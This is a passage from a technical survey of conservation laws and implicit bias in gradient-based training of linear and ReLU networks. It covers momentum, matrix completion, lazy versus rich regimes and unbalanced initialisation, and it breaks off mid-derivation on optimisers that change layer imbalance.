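A residual connection adds a block's input to its output. The added term contains no weights, and Marcotte and colleagues prove in their 2025 paper that a block has the same laws with it as without it. They also prove, for residual convolutional networks, that no law involves only the last layer of one block and the first layer of the next. A scalar example shows why. Let the model be

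y = (1 + w_4 w_3)(1 + w_2 w_1)x.

Under gradient flow, w_2² − w_1² and w_4² − w_3² stay constant inside the two residual blocks. Across the boundary between the blocks, w_3² − w_2² changes at a rate proportional to w_4 w_3 − w_2 w_1, so it drifts unless the two blocks' products are equal. In a plain chain of four factors, that difference would stay constant. The residual model still has a third conservation law, because it has four weights and its loss gradients all lie along one direction. That law mixes the weights of both blocks and is not a difference of two squares.

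The completeness proof by Tran and colleagues does not cover normalisation layers, which rescale a layer's signals to a standard size, or stacks of several attention layers. The proof extends each block's output to complex inputs and compares the points where the output becomes infinite. This method cannot handle the square roots that normalisation introduces.

If normalisation directly follows layer j, multiplying W_j by a positive number doesn't change the output, even if W_{j+1} stays fixed. This symmetry makes the gradient orthogonal to W_j, so ‖W_j‖_F² stays constant (neglecting the small number that implementations add to avoid dividing by zero). The next layer's norm can still change, so the usual law relating the two norms fails. Many transformers instead normalise the input to each residual block. Only the input changes, so the laws inside the block still hold.

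### Measured drift

In practice, training takes finite steps of size η, and each step changes the conserved quantities by an amount proportional to η². Marcotte and colleagues (2025) bound the expected drift under stochastic gradient descent, which estimates each gradient from a small batch of data. If the gradients and the curvature of the conserved quantity are bounded, the expected drift after k steps is at most a constant times η²k. For a fixed training time ηk, halving the step size halves this bound.

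Tran and colleagues tested the prediction on image transformers, trained on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet-1K, and on language models with the Qwen-3 architecture, trained on Penn Treebank and WikiText-103. They used the full dataset at every step for CIFAR-10 and Penn Treebank and small batches for the other two, with ten random starts per setting. For each type of block, they averaged the relative drift |h(now) − h(start)|/|h(start)| over its conservation laws. The drift grew in line with η²k for attention, rotary attention, SwiGLU and softmax routing, and was larger for larger step sizes.

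This supports the predicted scaling, but the measure is a poor guide to balance itself because it divides the drift by the starting imbalance. The same drift looks small when the initial imbalance is large, and very large when the factors start nearly balanced. The experiments also used gradient descent, whereas developers usually train language models with adaptive optimisers such as Adam, which follow different rules.

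### Momentum and other training rules

The balance law contains squares because of how gradient flow measures distance. Methods for factorising a matrix into non-negative factors often move each weight at a rate proportional to its size, −w ∂F/∂w, which keeps positive weights positive. *Keep the Momentum* (Marcotte, Gribonval and Peyré, 2024) shows that each hidden unit then conserves the plain sum of its outgoing weights minus the plain sum of its incoming weights. Natural gradient flow, which adjusts the direction of descent using the model's sensitivity to its weights, preserves all the ordinary conservation laws.

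Momentum does more damage. It makes each step continue partly in the direction of the previous one, and in the limit of small steps the weights behave like a particle with friction τ:

dẆ_j/dt + τẆ_j = −G_j,

where Ẇ_j = dW_j/dt is the velocity of layer j. The gradients of neighbouring layers still satisfy W_{j+1}^T G_{j+1} = G_j W_j^T, but they now control accelerations. Setting Ω_j = W_{j+1}^T Ẇ_{j+1} − Ẇ_j W_j^T, the product rule gives

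dΩ_j/dt + τΩ_j = Ẇ_{j+1}^T Ẇ_{j+1} − Ẇ_j Ẇ_j^T.

The right side is symmetric, so the antisymmetric part of Ω_j feels only friction, and for constant τ

e^{τt}(Ω_j − Ω_j^T)

stays constant. This is the law that Marcotte and colleagues find for linear networks. It resembles the angular momentum of a body slowed by friction. Under Nesterov's version of momentum, where τ = 3/t, the factor e^{τt} becomes t³.

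A conservation law under momentum has to involve velocity and time. If the gradient were zero, the weights would keep moving for a while, so no nonconstant function of the weights alone could stay fixed from every starting state. Their velocity would shrink as e^{−τt}, which the growing factor in the law offsets. Training usually starts with zero velocity, so these constants are usually all zero.

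The symmetric part of the equation governs the imbalance:

d²D_j/dt² + τ dD_j/dt = 2(Ẇ_{j+1}^T Ẇ_{j+1} − Ẇ_j Ẇ_j^T).

With momentum, D_j changes when neighbouring layers move unequally. For two 2 × 2 linear layers, momentum cuts the number of laws from three to one. For a two-layer linear network with r hidden neurons, the number falls from r(r+1)/2 to r(r−1)/2 if r is at most the number of inputs plus outputs. Networks with much wider hidden layers can gain laws because the state now includes the velocities. With two inputs, one output and ten hidden neurons, the number rises from 27 to 39.

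ReLU networks lose all their conservation laws, because the one that survives in linear networks concerns pairs of hidden neurons, and ReLU already breaks the laws for pairs. Marcotte and colleagues prove that no exact law remains for two-layer ReLU networks without biases, and they found none in 20 small random ReLU networks of up to four layers.

The drift is nevertheless bounded. Głuch and Urbanke show that without friction, the differences between the squared norms of neighbouring ReLU layers change by at most a constant times (F(0) − F*)t², where F(0) is the starting loss and F* its lowest possible value. This holds because the sum of loss and kinetic energy stays fixed, which limits the speed of the weights. With a constant friction coefficient τ, the bound does not grow with time. If the weights start at rest, friction can dissipate at most F(0) − F* of energy, and integrating the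 equation for the imbalance twice then shows that each difference changes by at most 2(F(0) − F*)/τ². Strong friction makes this bound small and brings the dynamics close to gradient flow.

Marcotte and colleagues tested how step size and momentum affect conservation in a ReLU network trained on the MNIST handwritten digits. The network had 784 inputs, hidden layers of 512 and 256 neurons, and 10 outputs. For each neuron in the first hidden layer, gradient flow would conserve the difference between the squared lengths of its incoming and outgoing weight vectors. They plotted this difference for one neuron. It stayed almost constant even at fairly large step sizes, and drifted noticeably only when training was close to unstable. Stronger momentum increased the drift, but the difference stayed within a limited range throughout the run, as the friction bound predicts.

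## Which solution does training recover when the factors start balanced?

Gradient flow keeps a balanced linear network balanced. Its layers therefore have the same nonzero singular values throughout training, and the singular vectors of neighbouring layers match. Arora, Cohen and Hazan used this to derive an equation for the product matrix W that does not contain the separate layers.

By the product rule, W changes at the rate

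dW/dt = Σ_j (W_L...W_{j+1}) (dW_j/dt) (W_{j−1}...W_1),

where j runs from 1 to L. Under gradient flow, dW_j/dt = −G_j. Substituting the chain-rule formula for G_j, in which G again holds the derivatives of F with respect to W, gives

dW/dt = −Σ_j A_j G B_j,

with A_j = (W_L...W_{j+1})(W_L...W_{j+1})^T and B_j = (W_{j−1}...W_1)^T(W_{j−1}...W_1).

This much is true of any linear network, but A_j and B_j still depend on the individual layers. Balance removes that dependence. Balanced layers have the form W_i = U_i S U_{i−1}^T, so the inner U's cancel and leave

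A_j = U_L S^{2(L−j)} U_L^T and B_j = U_0 S^{2(j−1)} U_0^T.

Since WW^T = U_L S^{2L} U_L^T and W^T W = U_0 S^{2L} U_0^T, both are fractional powers of matrices built from W alone:

dW/dt = −Σ_j (WW^T)^{(L−j)/L} G (W^T W)^{(j−1)/L}.

Raising a matrix to a fractional power keeps its eigenvectors and raises each eigenvalue to that power. The zeroth power is the identity. For two layers, the equation is dW/dt = −(WW^T)^{1/2} G − G (W^T W)^{1/2}. For two scalars, it becomes dw/dt = −2|w|F'(w). This agrees with the earlier formula because balance makes w_1² and w_2² both equal to |w|.

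When W has full rank, the sum on the right is an invertible linear map applied to G. Menon uses the inverse of this map to define the length of a small change in W, so that changes along large singular values count as short. Bah, Rauhut and colleagues (2019), in *Learning deep linear neural networks*, proved that W then follows the path of steepest descent for F among matrices of its starting rank, which is called a Riemannian gradient flow.

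### Why large singular values grow faster

Let σ_r be a singular value of W, with unit left and right singular vectors u_r and v_r. Then σ_r = u_r^T W v_r. Because u_r and v_r keep unit length, their derivatives are perpendicular to them. Changes in u_r and v_r therefore do not contribute to the change in σ_r, so dσ_r/dt = u_r^T (dW/dt) v_r.

Now u_r is an eigenvector of WW^T, and v_r an eigenvector of W^T W, both with eigenvalue σ_r². Term j of the equation for W therefore contributes σ_r^{2(L−j)/L} σ_r^{2(j−1)/L} = σ_r^{2−2/L} times −u_r^T G v_r. All L terms contribute the same amount, so

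dσ_r/dt = −L σ_r^{2−2/L} u_r^T G v_r.

*Implicit Regularization in Deep Matrix Factorization* (Arora, Hu and colleagues, 2019) proved this formula for any analytic loss. The factor −u_r^T G v_r, which I call the *pull* on σ_r, is the rate at which the loss falls as σ_r increases. If a single matrix were trained directly, dσ_r/dt would equal the pull. With L layers, dσ_r/dt is the pull multiplied by L σ_r^{2−2/L}.

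σ_r is raised to the power 2 − 2/L because a factor of σ_r^{1−1/L} enters twice. Each layer contributes a singular value of σ_r^{1/L} to the product, so a change in one layer's value is multiplied by the values of the other L−1 layers, which together equal σ_r^{1−1/L}. This factor appears once in the gradient for that layer's value and again when the resulting change passes into the product.

The exponent 2 − 2/L is 0 for one layer, 1 for two and 4/3 for three, and it approaches 2 as the depth grows. Small singular values barely change even when the gradient is large, while large ones change quickly, and this difference grows with depth.

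Arora, Hu and colleagues worked out the consequence for a square matrix W when the loss depends on a single linear measurement of W. Once the singular vectors stop turning, the ratios between the pulls on the singular values stay constant. The last column of the table applies their solution to two singular values that both start at 0.001, with one pulled half as hard as the other.

| Depth | Speed at σ = 1 divided by speed at σ = 0.01, equal pull | Weaker value when the stronger reaches 1 |
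|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 100 | 0.032 |
| 3 | 464 | 0.0060 |
| 4 | 1,000 | 0.0038 |

With three layers, the weaker value cannot exceed 0.008, however large the stronger one becomes, but it has no such limit with one or two layers.

### Two layers, two modes

Suppose the network has two layers and the loss is F = ½‖W − M‖_F², where M is a fully known target. Suppose also that W starts with the same singular vectors as M. The gradient is W − M, so the singular vectors stay where they are, and each singular value σ moves towards its own target μ without affecting the others:

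dσ/dt = 2σ(μ − σ).

Li, Luo and Lyu (2020), in *Towards Resolving the Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Matrix Factorization*, obtain the same equation for a symmetric factorisation UU^T. Its solution from a starting value σ_0 is

σ(t) = σ_0 μ / (σ_0 + (μ − σ_0)e^{−2μt}),

which reaches half the target at t = ln((μ − σ_0)/σ_0)/(2μ). From σ_0 = 0.001, a mode with target 1 takes until t ≈ 3.5, and a mode with target 0.1 until t ≈ 23.

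At t = 10 the first mode has nearly reached 1, while the second is still at 0.007. Stopping there recovers a matrix very close to the best rank-one approximation of M, which keeps only the largest singular value. By t = 40 the second mode has reached 0.097, and training has nearly recovered all of M. So when the target is fully known, the bias towards low rank affects only the order in which modes appear. Stopping early leaves out the small modes, which is useful if they are noise but harmful if they are signal.

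A third layer widens the gap. With the product again starting at 0.001, the half-way times become about 9 and 81. The modes take much longer to start rising, but the rise itself takes no longer than before. The larger mode goes from 10% to 90% of its target in about 2 units of time with either two or three layers.

This sequence requires a small start as well as balance. If both modes begin at 0.05, the smaller one is at half its target before training starts. Wendin and Altafini write in their survey that networks generally learn singular values one after another, from the largest down, if they start near zero, but all at once if they start far from it.

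### From gradient flow to gradient descent

Chou, Gieshoff and colleagues (2021), in *Gradient Descent for Deep Matrix Factorization*, proved a version of this result for ordinary gradient descent at any depth from two upwards. They take a symmetric target M and start every factor at α times the identity, which is exactly balanced. If the step size satisfies

η < 1/((3L − 2)K^{2L−2}), where K is the larger of α and ‖M‖^{1/L}

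and ‖M‖ is the spectral norm, then W converges to M with its negative eigenvalues replaced by zero. The theorem also bounds the number of steps that each eigenvalue needs.

Training from the identity cannot recover the negative eigenvalues of M. Each eigenvalue of W starts positive, and by the speed formula its speed vanishes as it approaches zero, so it cannot become negative. Making the first factor slightly smaller than the others unbalances them slightly and lets training recover M in full. Chou and colleagues regard the failure as a pathology of the identity start that rarely occurs in practice.

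They also located the periods when W stays close to each low-rank approximation of M. In one test, they trained two factors with α = η = 0.01 on a 200 × 200 matrix M with nonzero eigenvalues 10, 5 and 1. The depth-two formula, adjusted for finite steps, predicts that the three modes reach their half-way points at about 60, 110 and 460 steps. In the test, they tracked the sum of W's singular values divided by the largest, a continuous stand-in for rank. This ratio levelled off at 1, 1.5 and 1.6, the values for the best approximations of rank one, two and three, and the plateaus occurred when the theory predicted.

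*Stability of Low-Rank Implicit Regularization in Perturbed Deep Matrix Factorization* (2026) extends the analysis to targets with an added perturbation and gives conditions on the eigenvalues under which such periods exist. For general training data, *Convergence of gradient descent for learning linear neural networks* (2021) extends convergence theorems for gradient flow to gradient descent, under conditions on the step sizes.

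### Matrix completion and sensing

The bias matters more when the data do not determine the solution, as in matrix completion. Arora, Hu and colleagues built 100 × 100 matrices of rank 5 and rank 10 by multiplying Gaussian factors. They revealed randomly chosen entries, varying the number in steps of 250. They then trained products of two, three and four 100 × 100 factors, which could represent a matrix of any rank. They drew the starting weights independently from a Gaussian with standard deviation 0.001, used a step size of 0.001, and stopped training when the loss fell below 10⁻⁶ or after a million steps. They measured error as ‖W − W*‖_F/‖W*‖_F, where W* is the true matrix, and repeated each run with three random starts.

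Every depth recovered the matrix well when many entries were revealed. When few were revealed, three and four factors gave similar errors, both much lower than the error with two. The same pattern appeared in matrix sensing, where each observation is a weighted sum of the entries of W*, with random Gaussian weights.

A separate test on the rank-5 matrix with 2,000 revealed entries tracked the ten largest singular values during training. They stayed near zero at first and then rose quickly, more abruptly with three factors than with two. The same happened on 10,000 film ratings from the MovieLens dataset, a table of 943 users and 1,682 films. That test examined only the path of training and did not compare prediction errors.

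The comparison between depths is complicated by the starting weights, which had the same standard deviation at every depth, so deeper products started smaller. Entries of the starting product were typically about 10⁻⁵ with two factors and 10⁻⁷ with three. Arora, Hu and colleagues also tried starting weights two and four times smaller, which strengthened the low-rank bias with two factors and made no visible difference with three. The smallest two-factor product still started about six times larger than the original three-factor one. They accept that two factors might match three from a small enough start, though only one far below customary sizes. The experiments therefore show that depth helps at ordinary starting sizes, but not how much of the benefit would remain if the products started at the same size.

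Cao, Qian and colleagues (2022), in *A Dynamics Theory of Implicit Regularization in Deep Low-Rank Matrix Factorization*, reconstructed a 100 × 100 matrix of rank 6 from 30% of its entries, as a product of six factors. The loss fell in six stages, each a plateau followed by a steep drop. They used a form of the optimiser RMSProp that adapts a single step size for all weights to recent gradients, which changes the speed of training but not the direction of each step. Their theorem bounds the training time by a multiple of the rank, but does not prove that there is one stage per unit of rank.

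### Does training minimise a norm?

Gunasekar and colleagues (2017), in *Implicit Regularization in Matrix Factorization*, conjectured that gradient descent converges to the matrix with the smallest *nuclear norm*, the sum of the singular values, among all those that fit the data. The conjecture assumes two full-size factors, small enough steps and a start close enough to zero. Their experiments showed a clear bias towards a low nuclear norm, even with too few observations to recover the true matrix. They also proved the conjecture for symmetric measurement matrices that commute, meaning that multiplying them in any order gives the same result.

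The conjecture would have explained why training recovers low-rank matrices, since minimising the nuclear norm is a standard way to recover them. Arora, Hu and colleagues found two reasons to doubt it. First, they extended the proof for commuting measurements to every depth, which would suggest that depth makes no difference, but in their experiments it did. Second, they compared the trained products with the solutions of least nuclear norm for their completion problems. With many revealed entries, both matched the true matrix, so these cases could not test the conjecture. With few revealed entries, the trained products had a larger nuclear norm than those solutions but a lower *effective rank*, a continuous measure that equals k when a matrix has k equal nonzero singular values.

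Razin and Cohen (2020), in *Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning May Not Be Explainable by Norms*, then found a 2 × 2 problem in which every norm grows without limit during training. The two off-diagonal entries must equal 1 and the bottom-right entry must equal 0, while the top-left entry x is free. Every matrix that fits has determinant −1, so its two singular values multiply to 1. Both are 1 at x = 0, and they are about 10.1 and 0.099 at x = 10. The matrix can therefore approach rank one only if x, and with it every norm, grows without limit.

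Suppose the factors start balanced and the determinant of W is positive. Singular values cannot reach zero in finite time, so the determinant stays positive, and W can never equal a matrix that fits, because any such matrix has a negative determinant. The loss can still approach zero, but only if x diverges. For the determinant to stay positive, x times the bottom-right entry must exceed the product of the off-diagonal entries, and as the loss falls, that product approaches 1 while the bottom-right entry shrinks to zero. When the loss has fallen to 0.00005, x must be at least 98. Common random distributions give a positive starting determinant with probability one half, however small the weights. Razin and Cohen proved that the loss does reach zero in the limit for two factors that start at a multiple of the identity, and observed it in experiments at other depths.

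This problem has no finite solution of rank one, and the theorem covers only half of all starts. Changing the required zero to a small nonzero number ε partly addresses the first limitation. The norm then stays finite, but its guaranteed lower bound grows like 1/|ε|, so a small enough ε puts the norm as far above the minimum as one likes.

Li and colleagues gave a cleaner counterexample, with a finite solution. Six entries of a symmetric 4 × 4 matrix are known, and each is either 1 or 100. Of the matrices that fit these entries, the one with the smallest nuclear norm has rank 2 and nuclear norm 400. But as the initialisation shrinks to zero, gradient flow converges to a rank-1 matrix with nuclear norm 20,002, which also fits the entries.

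They explain this by a procedure they call *greedy low-rank learning*. Near W = 0 the gradient G is almost constant, so U, where W = UU^T, obeys dU/dt ≈ −GU. The component of U along the leading eigenvector of −G grows fastest and soon dominates, which makes W nearly rank one. Training then approaches a point where the loss cannot fall further at rank one. If this point minimises the loss, training ends there. Otherwise W leaves it along the leading eigenvector of the new −G, its rank rises to two, and the process repeats.

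Li and colleagues proved the result for the first stage, assuming that the leading eigenvalue of −G is positive and unique. For the later stages, they also had to assume that W approaches each stopping point in a suitable direction. In tests on a 20 × 20 matrix of rank 3 with 30% of its entries known, gradient descent followed the greedy path more closely when the starting weights were smaller. For three or more factors, they proved that training from a small multiple of the identity also follows a greedy procedure early on, and that this depends less on an extremely small start than with two factors.

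For single-output networks with three or more layers, whose loss has a nonzero gradient at W = 0, Arora, Cohen and Hazan proved that the right side of the equation for W is not the gradient of any function. Training a single matrix therefore cannot reproduce the path of W, whatever penalty is added to the loss. The end point could still minimise some norm, which is why the counterexamples were needed.

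Later accounts mostly describe the bias in terms of rank. In their 2025 survey, Wendin and Altafini cite earlier studies that concluded that learning from near zero tends to produce "greedy low rank" models. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) cites earlier work that favours rank over simple norms as a description of the bias, and notes that this work depends critically on a balanced start.

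Training does not always minimise rank either. If only the diagonal entries of a 2 × 2 matrix are known, and both equal 1, the matrix of all ones fits them and has rank 1. But when both factors start at a small multiple of the identity, every gradient is diagonal, so W stays diagonal and ends at the identity, which fits equally well but has rank 2. Arora, Hu and colleagues used a similar case in higher dimensions to rule out a family of measures that favour low rank more strongly than the nuclear norm does. Greedy learning fits the evidence better than either kind of minimisation, because it describes the order in which training adds dimensions and does not imply that the final rank is the lowest possible.

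### Rank one and alignment in classification

In a classifier with a single output, the last layer W_L is one row, so W_L^T W_L has rank one. If the layers are exactly balanced, they all have the same rank as W, so every layer has rank one from the start. Ji and Telgarsky proved that layers approach rank one even from unbalanced starts, when a linear rule separates the two classes and training drives the layers' norms to infinity.

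The conservation law explains why. Since

W_{L−1} W_{L−1}^T = W_L^T W_L − D_{L−1},

the layer before last differs from a rank-one pattern only by a constant matrix. If the spectral norm of D_{L−1} is 1, all singular values of W_{L−1} except the largest stay at or below 1. Once the largest reaches 100, the others are at most 1% of it. The same reasoning then passes down to the earlier layers. For each layer, the squared Frobenius norm exceeds the squared spectral norm by no more than a fixed amount throughout training. The leading singular vectors of neighbouring layers also align, with an error that shrinks as the layers grow.

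We learn little about the solution from this low rank, because a product with one row can never have rank above one. Training does select a direction, and Ji and Telgarsky showed that at any depth it is that of the maximum-margin classifier, which leaves the widest gap between the classes. Depth does affect the recovered matrix in matrix completion and sensing, where W has several singular values whose relative sizes can change.

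Radhakrishnan, Nichani and colleagues (2020), in *On Alignment in Deep Linear Neural Networks*, asked when alignment persists with several outputs. They call it an invariant of training if some start reaches zero error while neighbouring layers keep matching singular vectors and the vectors inside the network never turn. Put the training inputs in the columns of a matrix X and the desired outputs in the columns of Y. For three or more square layers and squared error, they proved that alignment is an invariant exactly when some orthogonal matrices U and V make both

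U^T Y X^T V and V^T X X^T V

diagonal. Factorising a known matrix satisfies this condition, as does training a network to reproduce its inputs. Most datasets do not. In matrix sensing, all the measurement matrices must share the same singular vectors, which rules out completion problems with two known entries in the same row or column.

This is consistent with the conservation law. Exact balance keeps the singular vectors of neighbouring layers matched on any data, but the theorem also requires those vectors to stay fixed. Under gradient flow, a balanced network can keep its layers aligned while their shared singular vectors turn together. The conservation law does not guarantee that a network that starts aligned but unbalanced will stay aligned.

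Radhakrishnan and colleagues trained networks with two hidden layers from aligned starts on random 9 × 9 regression data and on 256 images of handwritten digits. Alignment did not persist on either dataset, and on the digits it was lost with both squared error and cross-entropy.

Alignment is more restricted for convolutional layers, because each layer must come from a small family of matrices. If layers of size k × k have fewer than k − 1 free weights, and there are at least k training examples in general position, no aligned network fits the data unless all its layers are multiples of the identity. A 3 × 3 filter has nine weights, so this applies even to images of 4 × 4 pixels, where k = 16. In a test that the theorem doesn't cover, a convolutional network trained to reproduce a single digit image also did not stay aligned.

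## What changes when the factors are not balanced?

Imbalance changes how fast the product of the factors moves, and this can change where training ends. For two scalar factors with the conserved difference D = w_2² − w_1², the sum w_1² + w_2² equals √(D² + 4w²), so the speed of the product depends only on D and on the product itself:

dw/dt = −√(D² + 4w²) F'(w).

If |D| is much larger than 2|w| throughout training, the square root stays close to |D|. The product then moves as if we trained w directly with a step size |D| times larger. With squared error, it approaches its target exponentially. If D = 0, the square root is 2|w|, which gives the slow start and quick rise of balanced training.

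When the target is 1, the product starts at 0.001 and D = 10, the square root rises by only 2% during training. Almost all of the product's growth comes from the smaller factor, which grows from 0.0003 to 0.31, while the larger factor grows by 0.5%. If D = 0 instead, the square root grows a thousandfold, and both factors grow from 0.03 to 1.

Researchers call the first kind of training *lazy* and the second *rich*. They usually tell the two apart by checking whether the *tangent kernel* changes during training. This kernel measures how much a small gradient step on one example changes the output on another, and in this model it is w_1² + w_2² times the product of the two inputs. In lazy training the kernel hardly changes, so the network behaves like a model that is linear in its weights and its hidden features barely adapt to the task, whereas in rich training the kernel changes and the features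 adapt.

Imbalance also lets the product cross zero. A balanced product slows to a halt there, but an unbalanced one (D ≠ 0) moves at a speed of at least |D| times the gradient. This is why Chou and colleagues could recover negative eigenvalues once they made one factor slightly smaller than the others. In *From Lazy to Rich*, Dominé, Anguita and colleagues (2024) found the same effect in networks that must learn the reverse of a task they have already learned. In theory, balanced networks get stuck at a saddle point, while the unbalanced networks in the study always succeed.

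### Exact solutions for two layers

Dominé and colleagues solved the dynamics of a two-layer linear network whose imbalance is a multiple of the identity, D_1 = cI. They assume squared error, inputs that are uncorrelated with unit variance, and a hidden layer as wide as the smaller of the input and output layers. Let M be the matrix of correlations between outputs and inputs, which is the target for W. Stack W_1^T on top of W_2 to form a matrix Q. The product QQ^T then contains W_1^T W_1, W_2 W_2^T and W as blocks, and it obeys

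d(QQ^T)/dt = K QQ^T + QQ^T K − (QQ^T)².

Here K is a constant matrix with diagonal blocks −(c/2)I and (c/2)I and off-diagonal blocks M^T and M. This is a matrix Riccati equation, with the solution

QQ^T(t) = e^{Kt} Q_0 [I + Q_0^T (∫_0^t e^{2Ks} ds) Q_0]^{-1} Q_0^T e^{Kt},

where Q_0 is the starting value of Q. Each singular value μ of M gives K a pair of eigenvalues ±½√(c² + 4μ²), so the scalar formula reappears in the rate at which each mode settles.

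If W starts with the same singular vectors as M, the solution splits into separate scalar equations:

dσ/dt = √(c² + 4σ²)(μ − σ).

The table applies this to two modes with targets 1 and 0.1, both starting at 0.001.

| c | Half-way time, target 1 | Half-way time, target 0.1 | Smaller mode, as a share of its target, when the larger reaches 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.5 | 23 | 2% |
| 0.1 | 1.8 | 5.9 | 27% |
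| 1 | 0.60 | 0.68 | 78% |
| 10 | 0.069 | 0.068 | 90% |

Imbalance speeds up both modes, but it speeds up the smaller one far more. With c = 10, both modes have covered the same fraction of their distance at any given time, so W no longer stays nearly rank one for long.

The two layers also end up with different roles. With c = 10, the final singular values of W_2 are 3.18 and 3.16, and those of W_1 are 0.31 and 0.03. The larger layer scales both directions almost equally, and only the smaller layer reflects the structure of the task. Dominé and colleagues found this division of roles when the imbalance was large, whether positive or negative.

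### Faster convergence, and what it costs

For two scalars and squared error with target μ, the loss falls at the relative rate

−(dF/dt)/F = 2√(D² + 4w²) ≥ 2|D|.

The loss therefore decays at least as fast as e^{−2|D|t} from any starting product, even one whose sign is opposite to the target's. *Convergence and Implicit Bias of Gradient Flow on Overparametrized Linear Networks* (Min, Tarmoun and colleagues, 2021) starts from this bound and adds a second that does not require imbalance. If the starting product w(0) is closer to the target μ than zero is, w always stays at least |μ| − |w(0) − μ| away from zero, and the loss decays at a relative rate of at least four times that distance.

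Their theorem for two-layer linear networks requires imbalance in enough directions. Suppose the inputs span r directions and the network has k outputs. Here D_1 uses only the part of W_1 that acts on those r directions. Let a be the k-th largest eigenvalue of D_1 and b the r-th largest eigenvalue of −D_1, replacing either by zero if it is negative. The gap between the loss and its minimum then decays at least as fast as e^{−2s(a+b)t}, where s is the smallest nonzero eigenvalue of XX^T and the columns of X are the inputs. With two inputs, two outputs and two hidden neurons, D_1 = 3I gives a = 3 and b = 0, but D_1 = diag(3, −3), which has the same Frobenius norm, gives a = b = 0, so the theorem does not guarantee any decay.

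Very wide layers with random weights satisfy the condition. If h hidden neurons have weights of variance 1/h, the rows of W_2 and the columns of W_1 are nearly perpendicular vectors of length close to 1. D_1 then has k eigenvalues near 1 and r near −1, so a and b are both close to 1. Min and colleagues prove that such networks converge exponentially with high probability and end near the solution of smallest norm.

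In ordinary regression, this speed does not raise the rank of the solution. All solutions that fit the data are the same along the directions the inputs span. The one with the smallest norm is zero in every other direction, so it also has the lowest possible rank.

Matrix completion is different because a large imbalance can remove the low-rank bias that makes factorisation useful. In a square network with D_1 = cI and c large, W_2 W_2^T stays close to cI, so W moves almost as if it were a single trainable matrix. The gradient is zero at every unknown entry. When W starts near zero, training therefore fits the known entries and leaves the unknown ones near zero, which generally does not recover a low-rank matrix.

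The convergence rates are also for continuous time. Imbalance raises the curvature at the solution, so gradient descent needs smaller steps, which cancels part of the gain.

### Why it matters which layer is larger

The scalar speed formula contains D², so it is the same whichever factor is larger. The sign of D starts to matter when a neuron has several inputs. Let u be its vector of incoming weights and v its single outgoing weight. The neuron computes β·x with β = vu, and D = v² − ‖u‖² stays constant. If g is the gradient of the loss with respect to β, then

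dβ/dt = −v² g − (u·g)u.

The part of g along β is multiplied by v² + ‖u‖² = √(D² + 4‖β‖²), and the part perpendicular to β by v² alone, which equals

½(√(D² + 4‖β‖²) + D).

The first multiplier, which controls how fast β changes length, does not depend on the sign of D, but the second, which controls how fast β turns, does. When ‖β‖ = 1, the second multiplier is 10.1 for D = 10 and 0.099 for D = −10.

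Kunin, Raventós and colleagues (2024), in *Get rich quick*, solved this model exactly for inputs with X X^T = I. If β* is the target, the ratio ν = u·β*/v obeys an equation of its own,

dν/dt = ‖β*‖² − Dν − ν²,

and the outgoing weight then follows from dv/dt = v(ν + D − v²). Both equations have explicit solutions. When D is negative, v can pass through zero and make ν infinite, in which case they solve for 1/ν instead.

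When D is large and positive, β takes nearly the same path as it would under direct training, and the kernel stays almost constant. When D is large and negative, β first moves along its starting line to the best point on that line, then turns towards β* over a time proportional to |D|. In this case, training looks lazy at first and becomes rich later. Kunin and colleagues call a large positive D an *upstream* initialisation, because the earlier layer learns faster, and a large negative D a *downstream* one.

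With several outputs, the effect of the sign of D_1 depends on the shape of the network. Both papers find that linear networks that narrow from input to output train lazily when D_1 is large and positive, and have the delayed rich phase when it is large and negative. Networks that widen do the reverse. The larger layer hardly changes, so the smaller one has to fit the target with the larger one nearly fixed. A large first layer with fewer neurons than inputs passes on only some of the input directions, and if the target depends on others, the layer must eventually turn.

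In a ReLU network, the direction of u also determines which inputs activate the neuron. A neuron with large positive D and small β can turn quickly, which changes which examples activate it. The kernel depends on these activation patterns, so training is rich even though the weights move little. A neuron with large negative D keeps nearly the same direction, and training mostly changes the size of its contribution. The features then stay close to their random starting values, unless there are too few neurons to fit the data without changing them. Rapid feature learning needs near-balance in linear networks, but in ReLU networks a large outgoing weight can make feature learning faster.

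### Tests of unbalanced starts

Kunin and colleagues first tested this on data generated by a ReLU network with three hidden neurons. They trained networks of 50 hidden neurons on 1,000 examples with 100 inputs each, varying the overall size of the starting weights and D, with 16 random seeds. Small starting weights with a large positive D gave the lowest test error. In a two-dimensional version, the trained neurons lined up with those of the generating network when D = 1 but not when D = −1.

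They then changed the balance of larger networks by dividing the first layer's starting weights by a number α. In networks without normalisation, they also multiplied the last layer by α, which left the starting function unchanged. On MNIST digits, α controlled how much the kernel of a small convolutional network changed, and this change tracked the activation patterns more closely than it tracked how far the weights moved. On CIFAR-10 images, a network that started with smaller weights in its convolutional filters learned smoother filters, more like edge detectors, though test accuracy was similar for all values of α.

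In the synthetic hierarchical task, each class expands into pairs of symbols, which expand into further pairs, over three levels. A network with three hidden layers needed fewer examples to learn the rule when the first layer's initial weights were smaller. The last test was on *grokking*, in which a network fits its training examples early but generalises only much later. In a one-layer transformer trained on modular arithmetic, making the initial embedding weights smaller shortened this delay considerably, although embeddings make up less than 6% of the parameters.

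These experiments support the claim that fast-learning early layers help. The digit and hierarchical experiments match the theory most closely because they rescale two layers in opposite directions. In the other two experiments, only the early weights were smaller, and normalisation changes the conservation laws, so the benefit may not come from the difference between neighbouring factors.

*Hidden Gauge Controls Feature Specialization in ReLU Networks* (Wang, 2026) shows that imbalance can decide which neuron learns a feature. The target is a single ReLU neuron, and the inputs are Gaussian. Several trainable neurons start with the same direction, at most 60 degrees from the target's, and contribute equally to the output. One neuron has imbalance +D and the others have −D. If D is large enough, the neuron with +D learns the whole target and the contribution of every other neuron tends to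 zero. If all the neurons have the same imbalance, they share the target equally, but the final function is the same as in the first case.

A single neuron with imbalance +D aligns with the target in a time proportional to 1/D, and one with imbalance −D in a time proportional to D. The fast neuron removes the error that drives the slow neurons, which could otherwise still catch up. Wang proves that from then on their total rotation is at most a constant divided by D². They remain at the wrong angle, where any contribution would worsen the fit. Their outgoing weights shrink to zero while their incoming weights keep a length of about √D, as the conservation law requires. The theorem also holds for gradient descent with small enough steps, but the imbalance it needs grows with the number of neurons.

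### Optimisers that change the imbalance

So far D_1 has stayed constant. Suppose instead that an optimiser multiplies the gradient of each layer by its own positive number p_j, so that dW_j/dt = −p_j G_j. For two layers, W_2^T G_2 and G_1 W_1^T are still the same matrix A, and the product rule gives

dD_1/dt = −(p_2 − p_1)(A + A^T).

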